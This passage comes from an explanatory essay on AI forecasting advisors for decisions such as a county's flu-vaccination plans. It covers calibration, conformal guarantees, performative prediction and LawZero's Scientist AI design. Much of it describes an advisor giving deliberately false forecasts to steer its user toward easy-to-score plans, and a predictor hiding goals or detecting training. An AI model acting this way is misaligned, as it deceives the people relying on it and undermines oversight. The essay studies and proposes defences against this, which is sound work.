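with the sum running over all the options. They then trained the model on 261,561 questions, using cross-entropy. For many questions the target was the average of the recorded answer and the probabilities from another model, so the model could learn that some answers are uncertain. On a 100-point scale that combines accuracy and calibration, Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 79.6 before this training and 89.0 after it, while Jev scored 80.1.

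Their released software would be unsuitable for an advisor because it moves any yes-or-no probability between 20% and 80% to 19.9% or 80.1%, whichever is closer. A 25% chance of going over budget and a 45% chance would both appear as 19.9%.

Typed decision models are often well calibrated on their developers' tests. In *General Decision Models* (2026), the strongest had lower calibration errors than every text-writing model tested. *Intern-Decision* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested its model on 96 problems with exactly known probabilities, such as dice rolls. The model's calibration error was 0.213, which temperature scaling reduced to 0.089.

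Good calibration doesn't always lead to good decisions. *TypedBench* (2026) reports that the same model can be overconfident on one question and underconfident on another, so a single correction for the whole model can't fix both. When the task was to set the priority of support tickets and setting it too low was the worse mistake, users of the two most accurate models would have done better to follow the model's top answer than to act on its probabilities.

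Most of these tests also ask the model to classify a text, such as a customer's message, rather than predict the future. Brom asked Jev and Laya whether the next value in monthly data series would go up or down. Neither did better than giving the same answer every time.

### Thresholds that break their promises

Many organizations want to accept a model's answer when its confidence is high and have a person check the rest. Suppose the county wants at least 95% of the unchecked answers to be right. The obvious method is to choose the lowest confidence threshold above which at least 95% of past answers were right.

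Brom tested the obvious method of choosing a threshold, which is to stop where a sample of past answers only just reaches the target accuracy. In each of 190 evaluations of Jev and several versions of Laya, he repeatedly drew a sample, chose a threshold, and checked its accuracy on the whole set from which the sample came. He counted the method as failing an evaluation if accuracy fell below the target in clearly more than 5% of the draws. It failed in 147 of the 190 evaluations, because the true accuracy of a threshold chosen this way is about as likely to be below the target as above it.

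Learn then Test, a statistical method, adds a safety margin. It starts with the highest threshold and calculates the probability of getting results at least as good as the sample's if the true accuracy were only 95%. If that probability is 5% or less, the threshold passes and the method tests the next lower one. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed.

For example, suppose 200 past answers lie above a threshold. If 195 were right, the threshold fails, because a model with a true accuracy of 95% would do at least that well 6.2% of the time, which is above the 5% limit. With 196 right, the probability is 2.6% and the threshold passes. Simply checking that 95% of the answers were right would have accepted 190. Even with no errors, Learn then Test needs at least 59 answers to support a guarantee of 95% accuracy and 299 to support one of 99%.

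Learn then Test met its guarantee in all 190 evaluations, but it left more work for people because it accepted fewer answers. For Jev on Portuguese requests with a 99% guarantee, the obvious method accepted an average of 848 of every 1,000 answers, and Learn then Test accepted an average of 338.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction applies a similar idea to sets and ranges, widening them until they would have contained enough of the past results. Suppose the advisor had given a p10 and a p90 for 99 past campaigns. For each campaign, the officer's staff measures how far the result fell outside the range, using a negative distance if it fell inside. They then take the 80th smallest of the 99 distances. If it is 300 vaccinations, they extend the clinics' range by 300 at each end, from 500–4,000 to 200–4,300. The clinics' result then has at least an 80% chance of falling inside the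 wider range, even if the original forecasts were poor.

Poor forecasts lead to wide ranges. Brom applied the method to political claims that fact-checkers had rated on a six-level scale from false to true. The models could not rate claims reliably from their text alone. The conformal sets contained the right rating about 90% of the time, as intended, but included about four of the six ratings on average. Learn then Test accepted no answers because the models were not accurate enough at any confidence level. Asking only whether a claim was on the true or the false side of the scale worked better, with 95% to 97% of the 100 most confident answers being right.

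### When conditions change

Both methods assume that the new case and the past cases are exchangeable, as if they had all been drawn in random order from the same pool. If the new cases are harder than the past ones, the safety margin can disappear.

Brom set a threshold for Jev on English requests to guarantee that at least 95% of accepted answers would be right, then applied it to the same requests in 51 other language settings. The guarantee held in only 8 of them, and Learn then Test did no better than the obvious method, even though Jev's overall calibration error was at most 0.030 in every setting. The guarantee failed so often because accepted answers in English were right 96.2% of the time, which left a margin of only 1.2 percentage points. It held wherever accuracy dropped by 1.1 points or less and failed everywhere else.

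Small changes within one language can have the same effect. Typing errors and missing punctuation reduced Jev's accuracy by only about one or two points, but the 95% guarantee failed in 9 of 12 tests. When Brom searched for the most damaging typo in each of 200 Portuguese requests, that typo changed the answer of a specially trained version of Laya in 27.5% of cases. High confidence offered little protection, since many of the answers that changed had originally had a probability above 99.9%.

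A change of subject affects the probabilities themselves. Jev's calibration error was 0.020 on Portuguese requests and 0.171 on tweets about finance. Recalibrating on examples from the new subject works fairly well. With 1,000 examples per subject, Laya's error stayed below 0.05. Setting a new threshold in each language also helped. With Learn then Test, the standard version of Laya met its guarantee in 35 of the 51 settings, but in the typical setting it accepted only 4.5% of answers.

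Conditions can also keep changing after the recalibration. Brom simulated streams of requests in which new topics appeared or the correct labels changed partway through. With a fixed threshold, accuracy was below the promised 95% in about 95% of the periods after the change. Running Learn then Test again every 500 requests reduced that share to 37% for new topics and 21% for changed labels. This required people to supply the right answer for 302 of every 1,000 requests with new topics and 572 with changed labels.

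A county can do this for customer messages, which arrive by the hundred and take a clerk seconds to label. But it runs only one flu campaign a year, so collecting even the 59 results needed for a 95% guarantee would take 59 years, during which the vaccines, phones and population would change. The officer could use results from other counties instead, but the guarantee would then apply to a county picked at random from that pool. If most of the pool is urban, a rural county with a forecast risk of 15% could still face a risk of 36%.

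## Scoring forecasts for plans that nobody carries out

The Brier score, the log score and the CRPS all compare a forecast with a result, but only the plan that the officer carries out produces a result. She uses the forecasts to choose that plan, so an advisor can improve its score by steering her toward a plan that is easy to forecast.

Suppose a state grant depends on reaching a vaccination target, and the officer has two plans. School clinics (plan A) have a 60% chance of reaching the target, and posters (plan B) have a 10% chance. The advisor knows both probabilities exactly. The officer will choose the plan with the higher forecast, and the advisor's developers will grade that plan's forecast with the Brier score (lower is better).

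| Forecast for school clinics | Forecast for posters | Officer's choice | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | School clinics | 0.24 |
| 5% | 10% | Posters | 0.09 |

An honest forecast of an event with probability q has an expected Brier score of q(1 − q), which is 0.24 for the clinics and 0.09 for the posters. Lower scores are better, so the advisor gains by reporting 5% for the clinics, which leads the county to choose the posters and cuts its chance of getting the grant from 60% to 10%. The log score creates the same incentive.

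The advisor's record wouldn't reveal the problem. The advisor gives posters a 10% chance of success and 10% of poster campaigns succeed, so it is perfectly calibrated across all the forecasts that anyone can check. It has the right answer but gets a better score for reporting something else, so the problem isn't confounding.

Since the expected penalty, q(1 − q), is largest at 50%, the advisor scores best on plans that are almost sure to succeed or almost sure to fail. With two plans, the advisor can improve its score by giving the better one a falsely low forecast, so that the county picks the other, if their chances of success add up to less than 100%. If the chances were 90% and 30%, the advisor would score better by forecasting honestly. The advisor would therefore be least trustworthy when none of the county's plans is very promising.

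Scoring whole ranges doesn't help. If the officer's earlier forecasts for reminders (600 to 1,400 extra vaccinations) and mobile clinics (500 to 4,000) are roughly bell-shaped, an honest forecast has an expected CRPS of about 180 for reminders and 770 for mobile clinics. Lower is better, so the advisor would score better if the officer chose reminders, even though mobile clinics have a much higher p50.

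Hanson's decision markets have a similar weakness, because they cancel the bets on unchosen options. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that will invest in either solar or wind energy. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. An expert knows that solar's chance is really one-third. If she says so, the company picks wind, and she earns nothing for her correction. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar and she gets paid for correcting the solar forecast, even though wind was the better investment.

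### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

Steering is one form of a broader problem, which is that a forecast can change the outcome it is about. Such forecasts are called performative. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability of a run on a bank. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The chance of a run becomes 10% if the AI publishes 10%, 60% if it publishes 60%, and 90% if it publishes 90%, so all three forecasts are self-fulfilling.

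By the formula in the example, however, announcing that a run is certain gets the best expected Brier score, better than any of the three. Withdrawals then raise the chance of a run to about 95%, for an expected score of 0.054, compared with 0.09 for publishing 10%. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly accurate. For yes-or-no questions, developers can make the error as small as they like with special scoring rules, but these rules penalize mistakes at some probabilities enormously more than at others. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

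Other forecasts are self-defeating. A forecast of a surge in COVID-19 cases may lead a government to order social distancing, which prevents the surge. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes an extreme case in which no forecast can be right. The government orders distancing if the forecast chance of a surge is above 50%, and a surge always comes without distancing but never with it. Any forecast above 50% therefore prevents the surge, and any other forecast is followed by one.

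A conditional forecast avoids the circle. "Few cases with distancing, many without" is true whatever the government does after reading it. In general, this works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the chosen plan. With F for the forecast, the condition is

P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A)

so that once the plan is fixed, changing the forecast doesn't change the probability of any result. Boeken and colleagues proved that if all anyone knows is which things can influence which, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist only when this condition holds.

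The officer's table could easily violate this condition. If a newspaper reports that the school clinics have only a 60% chance of reaching the target, some parents may make a special effort to come. A vague plan could also violate it. "School clinics" leaves the number of nurses open, so a low forecast might lead the officer to hire more. The plan should therefore specify every detail that the forecast might influence. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that the condition may be hard to justify in practice.

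Even when the condition holds, the advisor still has an incentive to steer. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose forecast chance of dying is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. If the unit asks for a single forecast, the best-scoring answer is exactly 70%, so these patients don't get extra care and 90% of them die. If the unit asks for one forecast with extra care and one without, the advisor can answer honestly, but it scores better by claiming that extra care would raise the risk above 90%. The unit then withholds the care, and the advisor's expected Brier score is 0.09 instead of the 0.16 it would get by answering honestly.

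### Two impossibility results

The computer scientists Othman and Sandholm described this problem in 2010. They considered a user who always takes the plan with the best forecast, and a scoring rule that is symmetric, meaning it treats all outcomes alike. The Brier score is symmetric because it does not depend on whether the user hopes for a yes or a no. As Hudson explains, Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric rule applied to a single advisor can ensure that such a user gets the plan she would most prefer.

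In the worked example, the advisor at least reports the right probability for the posters, which is the plan that the officer carries out. Boeken and colleagues proved that even this can fail when nobody knows how the user will respond to a forecast. Suppose posters are so cheap that the officer will choose them if their chance of success is at least 15%, and will choose the school clinics otherwise. Honest forecasts lead to the clinics and an expected Brier score of 0.24. If the advisor reports 15% for the posters, whose true chance is 10%, she chooses posters and the expected score is

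(0.15 − 0.10)² + 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.0925

The penalty for exaggerating is much smaller than the gain from an easier plan. The same argument applies to any scoring rule, including the log score, that rates a slightly wrong forecast of an easy plan above an honest forecast of a hard one. The theorem covers both users who always respond to a forecast in the same way and users who give every plan some chance of being chosen, so random choice isn't enough by itself.

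These results can be avoided in several ways, because they assume a single advisor, a user whose choice depends on the forecast, and a score that depends on neither what she wants nor how likely she was to choose each plan.

### Random choice with weighted scores

Chen and colleagues have the user choose partly at random and divide each score by the probability of choosing that plan. Suppose the officer takes the plan with the higher forecast nine times out of ten and the other plan otherwise. The table gives the advisor's expected Brier score.

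| Officer's choice and scoring | Honest forecasts | 5% for school clinics |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the higher forecast | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Takes it 90% of the time, ordinary scores | 0.225 | 0.135 |
| Takes it 90% of the time, weighted scores | 0.33 | 0.63 |

Honest forecasts earn the advisor a better score only when the scores are weighted. With honest forecasts, the officer chooses the clinics 90% of the time, and the weighting divides the advisor's score by 0.9 when she does, so the clinics contribute their full 0.24. The posters contribute 0.09 in the same way. The false 5% forecast for the clinics would contribute 0.54, however rarely the officer chose them. On average, the advisor gets the score it would have gotten if she had carried out both plans.

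Chen and colleagues compare the method to an overworked teaching assistant who grades only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to be graded, students will neglect the others. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being graded and giving more weight to the less likely ones when they are graded.

This approach essentially requires giving every plan some chance of being carried out. Suppose two advisors disagree only about a plan that the officer never takes. Any report has the same expected score for both, so the same report is best for both, but it can't be honest for both.

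This makes the officer's decisions worse. Choosing the posters one time in ten lowers her chance of getting the grant from 60% to 55%. Choosing them one time in a hundred lowers it only to 59.5%, but the developers then have to multiply the posters' score by 100. If the posters succeed after a forecast of 10%, the score is 81 instead of 0.81, and a few such results could dominate the training. Hudson points out that very small probabilities require very large amounts of data, and that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad plan at random. Few health officers could justify to their board running a hopeless campaign to make an advisor's forecasts more honest.

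A state could spread the cost by drawing lots among many counties that use the same advisor. If it then carries out a plan several times under the same forecast, another remedy becomes possible. Boeken and colleagues grade only the part of the Brier score that comes from error, without the part that comes from the plan's uncertainty. If n counties carry out a plan with forecast f, and a fraction p̂ of them succeed, the score for that plan is

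(p̂ − f)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1)

On average, this score equals the squared gap between the forecast and the true probability. An honest forecast therefore has an expected score of zero for any plan, so the advisor can't improve its expected score by steering the county toward an easy one. But it faces no penalty for reporting 5% for school clinics if no county then runs them.

### Scores tied to the user's results

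Developers could instead reward the advisor for the plan's result. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020) compare this to giving an expert shares in a company. If the advisor gets one point when the county reaches its target and nothing otherwise, honest forecasts earn 0.6 points on average, while using a false forecast to get the clinics rejected earns 0.1.

The advisor would earn the same 0.6 points if it reported 99% for the clinics, so this reward leads it to the better plan without producing an accurate probability. Oesterheld and Conitzer solve this by offering the expert more shares at rising prices. The expert buys until the next share costs more than it is worth, so the point where it stops shows the plan's expected value.

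The RLCR reward, one point for a correct answer minus the Brier score, has the same structure. If the point is given for a successful plan instead of a correct answer, the reward averages 0.36 for an honest forecast of the clinics and 0.01 for an honest forecast of the posters. It therefore favors both choosing the better plan and giving the right probability for it.

This gives a complete forecast for the chosen plan when the only question is whether it succeeds. But the officer also wants a p10 and a p90 for the number of extra vaccinations. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that a score that always favors the best plan can't also strictly reward accuracy about anything in that plan's outcome distribution except its expected value to the user. Any such reward would be easier to earn on a predictable plan, so the advisor would again have an incentive to steer the user toward one.

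Boeken and colleagues found a partial way around this that works when the plans' chances of success are known to differ by at least some minimum amount. Suppose the developers know that the two chances differ by more than 40 percentage points. They could give the advisor one point for success plus an accuracy bonus of 0.4 × (1 − Brier score). The advisor would then earn an average of 0.90 points by being honest and 0.46 by sinking the clinics. If the multiplier were 4 instead of 0.4, it would earn 3.64 by being honest and 3.74 by sinking the clinics. The bonus must therefore be tiny when the plans are nearly equal, which is when the officer most needs accurate forecasts to choose between them.

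Two experts can also divide the work, as in an example from Oesterheld and Conitzer. One recommends a plan and is paid according to its result, while the other forecasts that plan's outcome and is paid by the Brier score. The forecaster can't change the recommendation, so it has nothing to gain from a false forecast. The officer would get a full distribution for the recommended plan, but no trustworthy forecasts for the others.

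All of these scores require someone to express the officer's goals as numbers, which the advisor was supposed to make unnecessary. They also reward the advisor for what happens in the county, much as developers reward an agent for completing a task. Hudson adds that the method can fail if the outcome changes what the user wants or her ability to report it.

An advisor may also have a stake in the choice apart from its score. For example, a staffing agency that supplied the advisor would earn more from clinics than from posters. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) examines how such a stake gives an expert an incentive to misreport whenever an honest forecast might lead the user to choose a plan the expert dislikes. It proposes compensating the expert for what it loses when the user chooses such a plan. This remedy assumes that the choice doesn't affect the event being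 forecast, so it would not solve the officer's problem by itself.

### Competing advisors

Hudson's remedy uses two or more advisors and doesn't require anyone to state the user's goals. With two advisors, each one's score is the other's Brier score minus its own, so one can gain only what the other loses. If both are equally accurate, both get zero, whether the plan is easy or hard to forecast. An advisor that steers the officer toward posters gains nothing, because this lowers both Brier scores equally.

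The officer also needs a rule for handling disagreements. One that works is to use the more favorable of the two forecasts for each plan and then take the best plan. Suppose both advisors report 5% for the school clinics and 10% for the posters. She chooses posters, and both advisors score zero. Either could do better by switching to an honest 60% for the clinics. She would then choose the clinics, and the honest advisor would gain

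0.5425 − 0.24 = 0.3025

on average. Exaggerating doesn't pay either. An advisor that reports 90% for the posters gets them chosen, but loses 0.64 on average to a rival that reports 10%.

Hudson proved that with this rule, the officer gets the best plan whenever neither advisor can improve its score by changing its forecasts while the other's stay the same. Among symmetric scores, only zero-sum ones can reward honesty in this way, so developers are unlikely to create this incentive by accident.

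The proof assumes that the advisors have the same information, and the result can fail when they don't. Suppose both know that the clinics have a 60% chance. One also knows that the posters have a 50% chance, while the other believes it is 10% and reports that. If the better-informed advisor is honest, the officer takes the clinics and it scores zero. If it reports 61% for the posters, she takes those instead, and it scores

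(0.50 − 0.10)² − (0.61 − 0.50)² = 0.148

on average. It exaggerates to get the officer to choose the plan on which its rival is most mistaken. Two copies of one model would have nearly the same information, which would reduce this problem, but they would also share most of their errors.

The forecasts for rejected plans are also less reliable. An advisor loses nothing by being moderately wrong about a plan that nobody carries out, although a large enough error gives its rival a reason to get that plan chosen. The officer could strictly reward honesty about every plan by always carrying out one on which the advisors disagree. But real forecasts nearly always differ a little, so she would be choosing plans almost at random. She would do better to choose at random only among plans she is willing to carry out. Hudson proved that, under certain conditions, this rewards honesty about all of those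 plans without requiring her to carry out a disastrous one.

### Outcomes that the forecast could not affect

Developers can remove the reward for steering by training only on outcomes that were settled before the advisor made its forecast, or that its forecast could not influence. Suppose the training records include 100 counties that ran school clinics, 60 of which reached their targets. Forecasting 5% for each county gives an average Brier score of 0.54, while forecasting 60% gives 0.24, and lower scores are better. The advisor scores best by forecasting honestly because its forecast can't lead those counties to use posters instead.

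In the training on past news questions by Turtel and colleagues, forecasts cannot affect the outcomes used to score them, because the events have already happened. The same can be true in simulated paired worlds, but only if the simulated officer chooses her plan without seeing the forecast. Letting her see it would make the simulation more realistic but worse for training. If developers gave each of several forecasts to a separate copy of the county, and the officer acted on it, the forecast that made the clinics fail would tend to score best, and the training would make such forecasts more frequent.

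Oesterheld and colleagues analyze a version of this training for forecasts that people do act on. Each round adjusts the forecast while holding the outcome's current probability fixed, then people respond to the new forecast and the process repeats. Under suitable conditions, the forecast settles at an accurate value. In the bank example, it would settle at 10% if it started below 60%, and at 90% if it started above. The training does not favor the calmer 10% result, so an honest forecast can still be one that the bank's customers would regret.

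Relying on past cases brings back confounding and leaves few examples of unusual plans. New results from the county may not supply the missing examples. If the advisor mistakenly gives the school clinics a 5% chance of success, nobody runs them, and no result ever corrects the mistake. This can happen even if the advisor has no incentive to mislead anyone. Boeken and colleagues proved that retraining on new results leads to correct forecasts when the forecast affects the outcome only through the plan, but the proof also requires that every plan keep some chance of being chosen.

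### From ideal advisors to trained models

The impossibility results and the guarantees for random choice, shares and competition are theorems about an ideal advisor that knows the probabilities and finds the report with the best expected score. They show which behavior a score rewards, but a trained model may never learn that behavior, or may learn it only partly.

Hudson tested the competition idea on small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. The better an action's forecast outcome was for the simulated user, the more likely she was to take it. The training adjusted the forecasts partly according to their effect on her choice, which is the simplest way to encourage steering. Networks trained without competition became more accurate about the actions she took, but their accuracy across all actions improved early and then fell, and her results stopped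 improving. With zero-sum scores, both accuracy and her results kept improving.

In another experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to steer and tried to train them to stop. One method left the forecast's effect on the user's choice out of training, which resembles training on past data alone. Competition between two identical copies of the network worked about as well. Competition between two slightly different versions reduced steering faster and further, and gave the user better results. This suggests that competition can still work when advisors have slightly different information, but the differences here came from randomly switching off parts of one network, and separately trained advisors could differ much more.

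Results from such small networks don't show whether a language model would learn to steer. To steer deliberately, it would have to predict how the officer will respond to its forecasts, which a capable model could probably do. It might also steer without deliberating. If developers graded live forecasts, training could strengthen a habit of underrating uncertain plans because forecasts made with that habit scored better.

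Safe training data may not be enough to prevent this. Hudson suggests that a model trained only on past cases might start steering outcomes once its forecasts can affect them, particularly if it has learned to search for high-scoring forecasts. Selection after training could also favor steering. Suppose a company runs ten versions of its advisor in real counties and keeps the one with the best Brier score. A version that gets uncertain plans rejected could beat an honest one, even if no developer trained it to do so. A county that compares vendors by their track records could make the same mistake.

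A developer could test for steering by asking a model for the same forecasts under two descriptions of what will happen next. In one, the officer will carry out only the plan with the higher forecast. In the other, similar counties will carry out both plans, and both forecasts will be graded. The school clinics have a 60% chance either way, so a model that gives them 60% when both plans will be carried out, but much less when only one will be, is adjusting its forecast to influence her choice.

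## Whether a forecaster can be kept from becoming an agent

An advisor that gives school clinics a falsely low forecast so that the county will run posters is already behaving like an agent, because it picks its output for the effect that the output will have. The case for building an advisor that never does this has three premises:

- A system can predict the consequences of actions without preferring some consequences to others.
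- Developers can train a system to be accurate without giving it preferences of this kind.
- A system that only forecasts is useful enough that people will choose it over an agent.

The last premise matters because a safe advisor that nobody uses wouldn't make anyone safer.

### Picking a few plans out of billions

Weather forecasters predict storms without wanting them, so forecasting the result of a single plan doesn't seem to require a preference. The problem arises when there are many possible plans. Suppose the officer has 40 possible clinic sites and enough money for 8. She can choose the sites in about 77 million ways. If she can also choose whether to send a text reminder in each of the 12 weeks, she has about 315 billion plans. At one forecast per second, an advisor would need about 10,000 years to forecast them all, and the officer has time to read perhaps five.

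Something has to pick those five. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) raised this as one of its objections to Karnofsky's tool AI. Yudkowsky pointed out that even Google Maps doesn't check every route. A route planner needs a search method that concentrates on promising roads, and the faster methods return a good route that may not be the best. For harder problems, the answer depends partly on the user's goal and partly on which plans the search generates easily.

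Yudkowsky's best example is the Rubik's Cube, where predicting the result of a sequence of turns is easy but finding a short solution is hard. Researchers needed 15 years to prove that some positions take at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves every position within 20. This counts against Karnofsky's view that only the prediction component had to exceed what people and computers could already do. To find better plans than people do, a system may have to do original research and write its own code.

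The search also needs a standard for what makes one suggestion better than another, and Yudkowsky thought the obvious standards all go wrong. If the system scores well when the user has accurate beliefs, it can make a grim prediction that comes true because the user believes it. If it scores well when the result is good, it may say something false that leads to one. If it scores well when the user is happy, it can score well by talking the user into taking drugs. He argued that an instruction to only make suggestions is "just more English" until somebody writes down the standard in mathematics.

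The best reply is to have the forecaster not search for plans. Yudkowsky counted four parts of Karnofsky's design that nobody had explained: understanding what the user wants, modeling the world, finding good plans without checking them all, and explaining the result. An advisor that forecasts only the plans the officer's staff bring to it doesn't need to understand what the user wants or find good plans. The staff will miss some good plans, but they know what they want a plan to achieve. If they need more ideas, a separate program can propose them. LawZero's *Research* page describes this division, with a generator that proposes ideas and a neutral estimator that checks them.

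This answers only part of the objection. Forecasting the effect of a new vaccine may also take something like original research, so a strong predictor must search for explanations even if it never searches for plans. Developers can score those explanations by how well they fit the data, which involves no preference about what happens next. But the system would still run a powerful search, and the safety of that search would depend on how training had shaped it.

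Yudkowsky thought that tool AI might be the right approach, but that building it safely would take nearly the same specialists as building a safe agent. He also admitted that he had made little progress in saying precisely what is gained when a person approves an AI's suggestion.

### Separating claims from facts

Bengio traces unintended goals to two stages of training. In the first, models learn to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals, and they reproduce those goals along with the patterns in the text. In the second, reinforcement learning rewards models for completing tasks or pleasing raters, and after training they continue to behave as if they were still being rewarded. Scientist AI, the LawZero project he leads, has a remedy for each.

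To prevent imitation, Bengio and colleagues propose marking which statements in the training data are facts and which are claims. A chatbot that trains on the sentence "evening hours doubled clinic attendance" learns to write such sentences. In their design, the data would instead state that the county's newsletter made this claim in May 2025. Only direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven statements enter as facts. Everything else is recorded as something a named source said, with the date and place. A greeting becomes the fact that somebody said hello, and a character's plea not to be switched off becomes evidence about the character or its author. The predictor is trained to explain why people write such things, so its training does not encourage it to write them itself.

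The predictor must also estimate how likely the recorded claims are to be true. During training, a second model called the Explainer generates unobserved statements that could explain each record. If the record is that somebody claimed X, these statements must include "X is true". The predictor gives each statement a probability and learns from how well the statements together explain the data.

The ideal answer is the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability that remains after starting from a prior probability and taking all the data into account. For a hypothesis H and data D,

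P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

Suppose the officer wonders whether evening hours raise attendance, and the predictor starts at 50%. Three counties have reported that they do. A county would report this 80% of the time if it's true, and still 40% of the time if it's false, because health departments like to announce successes. Three independent reports raise the probability to 89%. If two of the counties copied the third's press release, the predictor has only one independent report, and the probability is 67%. The source and date on each record let the predictor tell these cases apart.

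Nobody can calculate this posterior exactly for the whole world, so a neural network would have to approximate it. The marking step doesn't exist yet. Bengio and colleagues specify what it must achieve but give no algorithm, and it looks difficult. For example, if a clerk typed a county's count of flu shots into a spreadsheet, their cautious default would probably mark that count as a claim rather than a measurement. Much of what matters to a health department would then enter as claims, and the predictor would have to learn what "true" means mainly from laboratory data, software and mathematics, then apply it to flu clinics. Bengio and colleagues treat this generalization as an assumption for developers to test, for example by asking the same question once as a fact and once as a claim and checking whether the answers differ as they should.

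### Training that ignores consequences

Marking the data doesn't remove every way a forecaster could acquire a goal. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a Brazil player who wants to predict the World Cup result correctly. He can predict that Brazil will lose and then play badly on purpose.

Consequence-invariant training is meant to remove any reward for influencing events through forecasts. Training must never reward, penalize, rank or select a version of the predictor because of what its answers would cause. Developers therefore can't adjust the predictor using the results of its own released forecasts, or keep whichever saved version had the lowest error after release. They can still train it to predict the consequences of its answers, as long as they reward it only for predicting those consequences accurately and not for causing them. The predictor also keeps no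 memory between questions, which makes it harder to carry out a scheme that spans many questions.

Bengio and colleagues also define consequence-invariant training mathematically. They consider rearrangements of the possible futures that leave the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor and its rearranged version alike.

They illustrate the idea with a number that moves one step left or right at a time. Publishing a forecast makes it come true, as long as the stated chance of a step to the right is between 25% and 75%. A scheming predictor could steer the number to 5 by forecasting steps to the right whenever the number is below 5 and steps to the left whenever it is above. But left and right are mirror images here, so a consequence-invariant predictor's forecasts must be mirror images too, and at 0 it has to forecast a 50%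 chance of a step to the right. The scheming predictor would forecast a higher chance at 0, so it is not consequence-invariant.

In the same example, a predictor that steers the number toward 0 still meets the definition, because 0 is its own mirror image. The protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has, which Bengio and colleagues do not analyze. Vaccination and illness are not mirror images, so it's hard to say how much the definition would protect the county. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that an outsider would find it hard to verify the property from a system's answers. A developer would have to establish it from the training code.

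### The guardrail and the safety bound

An honest forecast can still be dangerous, so Scientist AI includes a guardrail that withholds risky answers. Software around the predictor asks it for the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released (p₁) and if it is withheld (p₀). It then calculates the rise in log-odds:

rise = ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀/(1 − p₀))

The software withholds a forecast if releasing it would raise the log-odds of a harm by a set threshold or more. Suppose the threshold is 1 and a county asks how many people would come for a vaccine if it falsely announced that supplies were about to run out. Releasing the forecast would raise the chance of a jammed emergency line from 1% to 4%, a log-odds rise of 1.42, so the software would withhold it. It would release a forecast that raised the chance of some harm from 20% to 22%, because that rise is only 0.12. Using log-odds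 makes the guardrail strict about harms that are normally rare.

The guardrail's weakness is that it relies on the same predictor. If training accidentally produced a predictor with a hidden goal, that predictor could understate the harm from its own answers and so approve them. The strongest objection to the claim that developers can train for accuracy without creating preferences is that a goal might appear even though nothing rewarded it.

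Bengio and colleagues answer with a bound on the probability of such an accident. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm, compared with never answering at all, by more than a limit set by the designers. Then, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R and C describe a huge number of imagined networks with random starting weights, grouped by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply that share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. If C were a billion instead, the bound would be 100%, which guarantees nothing.

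The proof takes a few lines of algebra, so the main uncertainty is whether C and R are small. Nobody can calculate either one directly. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In their example, the predictor serves as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and seriously harming 100 users might require it to misjudge 100 messages for each of them. If each mistake had a 1% chance and the mistakes were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They argue that C is small because no training signal points toward the dangerous predictors.

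The figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ is a misleading illustration because a neural network's mistakes are rarely independent. The more capable models that Merrill and colleagues tested made the same error across simulated epidemics because they had all learned to extend rapid growth too far. A single faulty rule, such as treating every message that sounds medical as safe, could produce all 10,000 mistakes. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and Bengio and colleagues concede that dangerous predictors might not be rare if a network can make the harmful mistakes with little effect on its training score. They suggest searching for dangerous predictors among networks with similar scores. Such a search could refute the claim that R is small by finding many of them, but it couldn't prove the claim.

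The argument also assumes that the prior and the data are neutral, meaning nobody chose them to make the ideal answers cause harm, and that the designers named the right harm. Finally, it assumes that the guardrail would be adequate even with a perfect predictor. It might not be, because small risks can add up. If the threshold is 0.1 and the software releases 50 answers that each raise the log-odds of the same harm by 0.09, the total rise is 4.5, which multiplies the odds by about 90.

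Bengio and colleagues exclude from their bound honest, uncoordinated mistakes that come from too little data or computing power. They also exclude people who misuse accurate forecasts, attackers who craft deceptive questions, interactions between several predictors, and agents that somebody builds on top of the predictor. Honest mistakes are the most likely problem for the officer. If an advisor underestimates the risk of an overrun because few rural counties appear in its data, she loses as much money as she would if it had underestimated the risk deliberately.

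Experiments could settle some of this, but there seem to be none yet with a trained Scientist AI predictor. LawZero's research page listed none in late November 2026, though the list was incomplete and omitted the safety paper. The page does describe an experiment on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The models could easily detect when and where researchers had disturbed their internal activity. One of these disturbances, dropout, is a common training technique, so a model might be able to detect when it is in training. That would make hidden goals harder to find, because a model could behave differently once training ended.

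More direct evidence may come soon. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing power to train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI. Be Giant reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

### Causes, and the predictor's own influence

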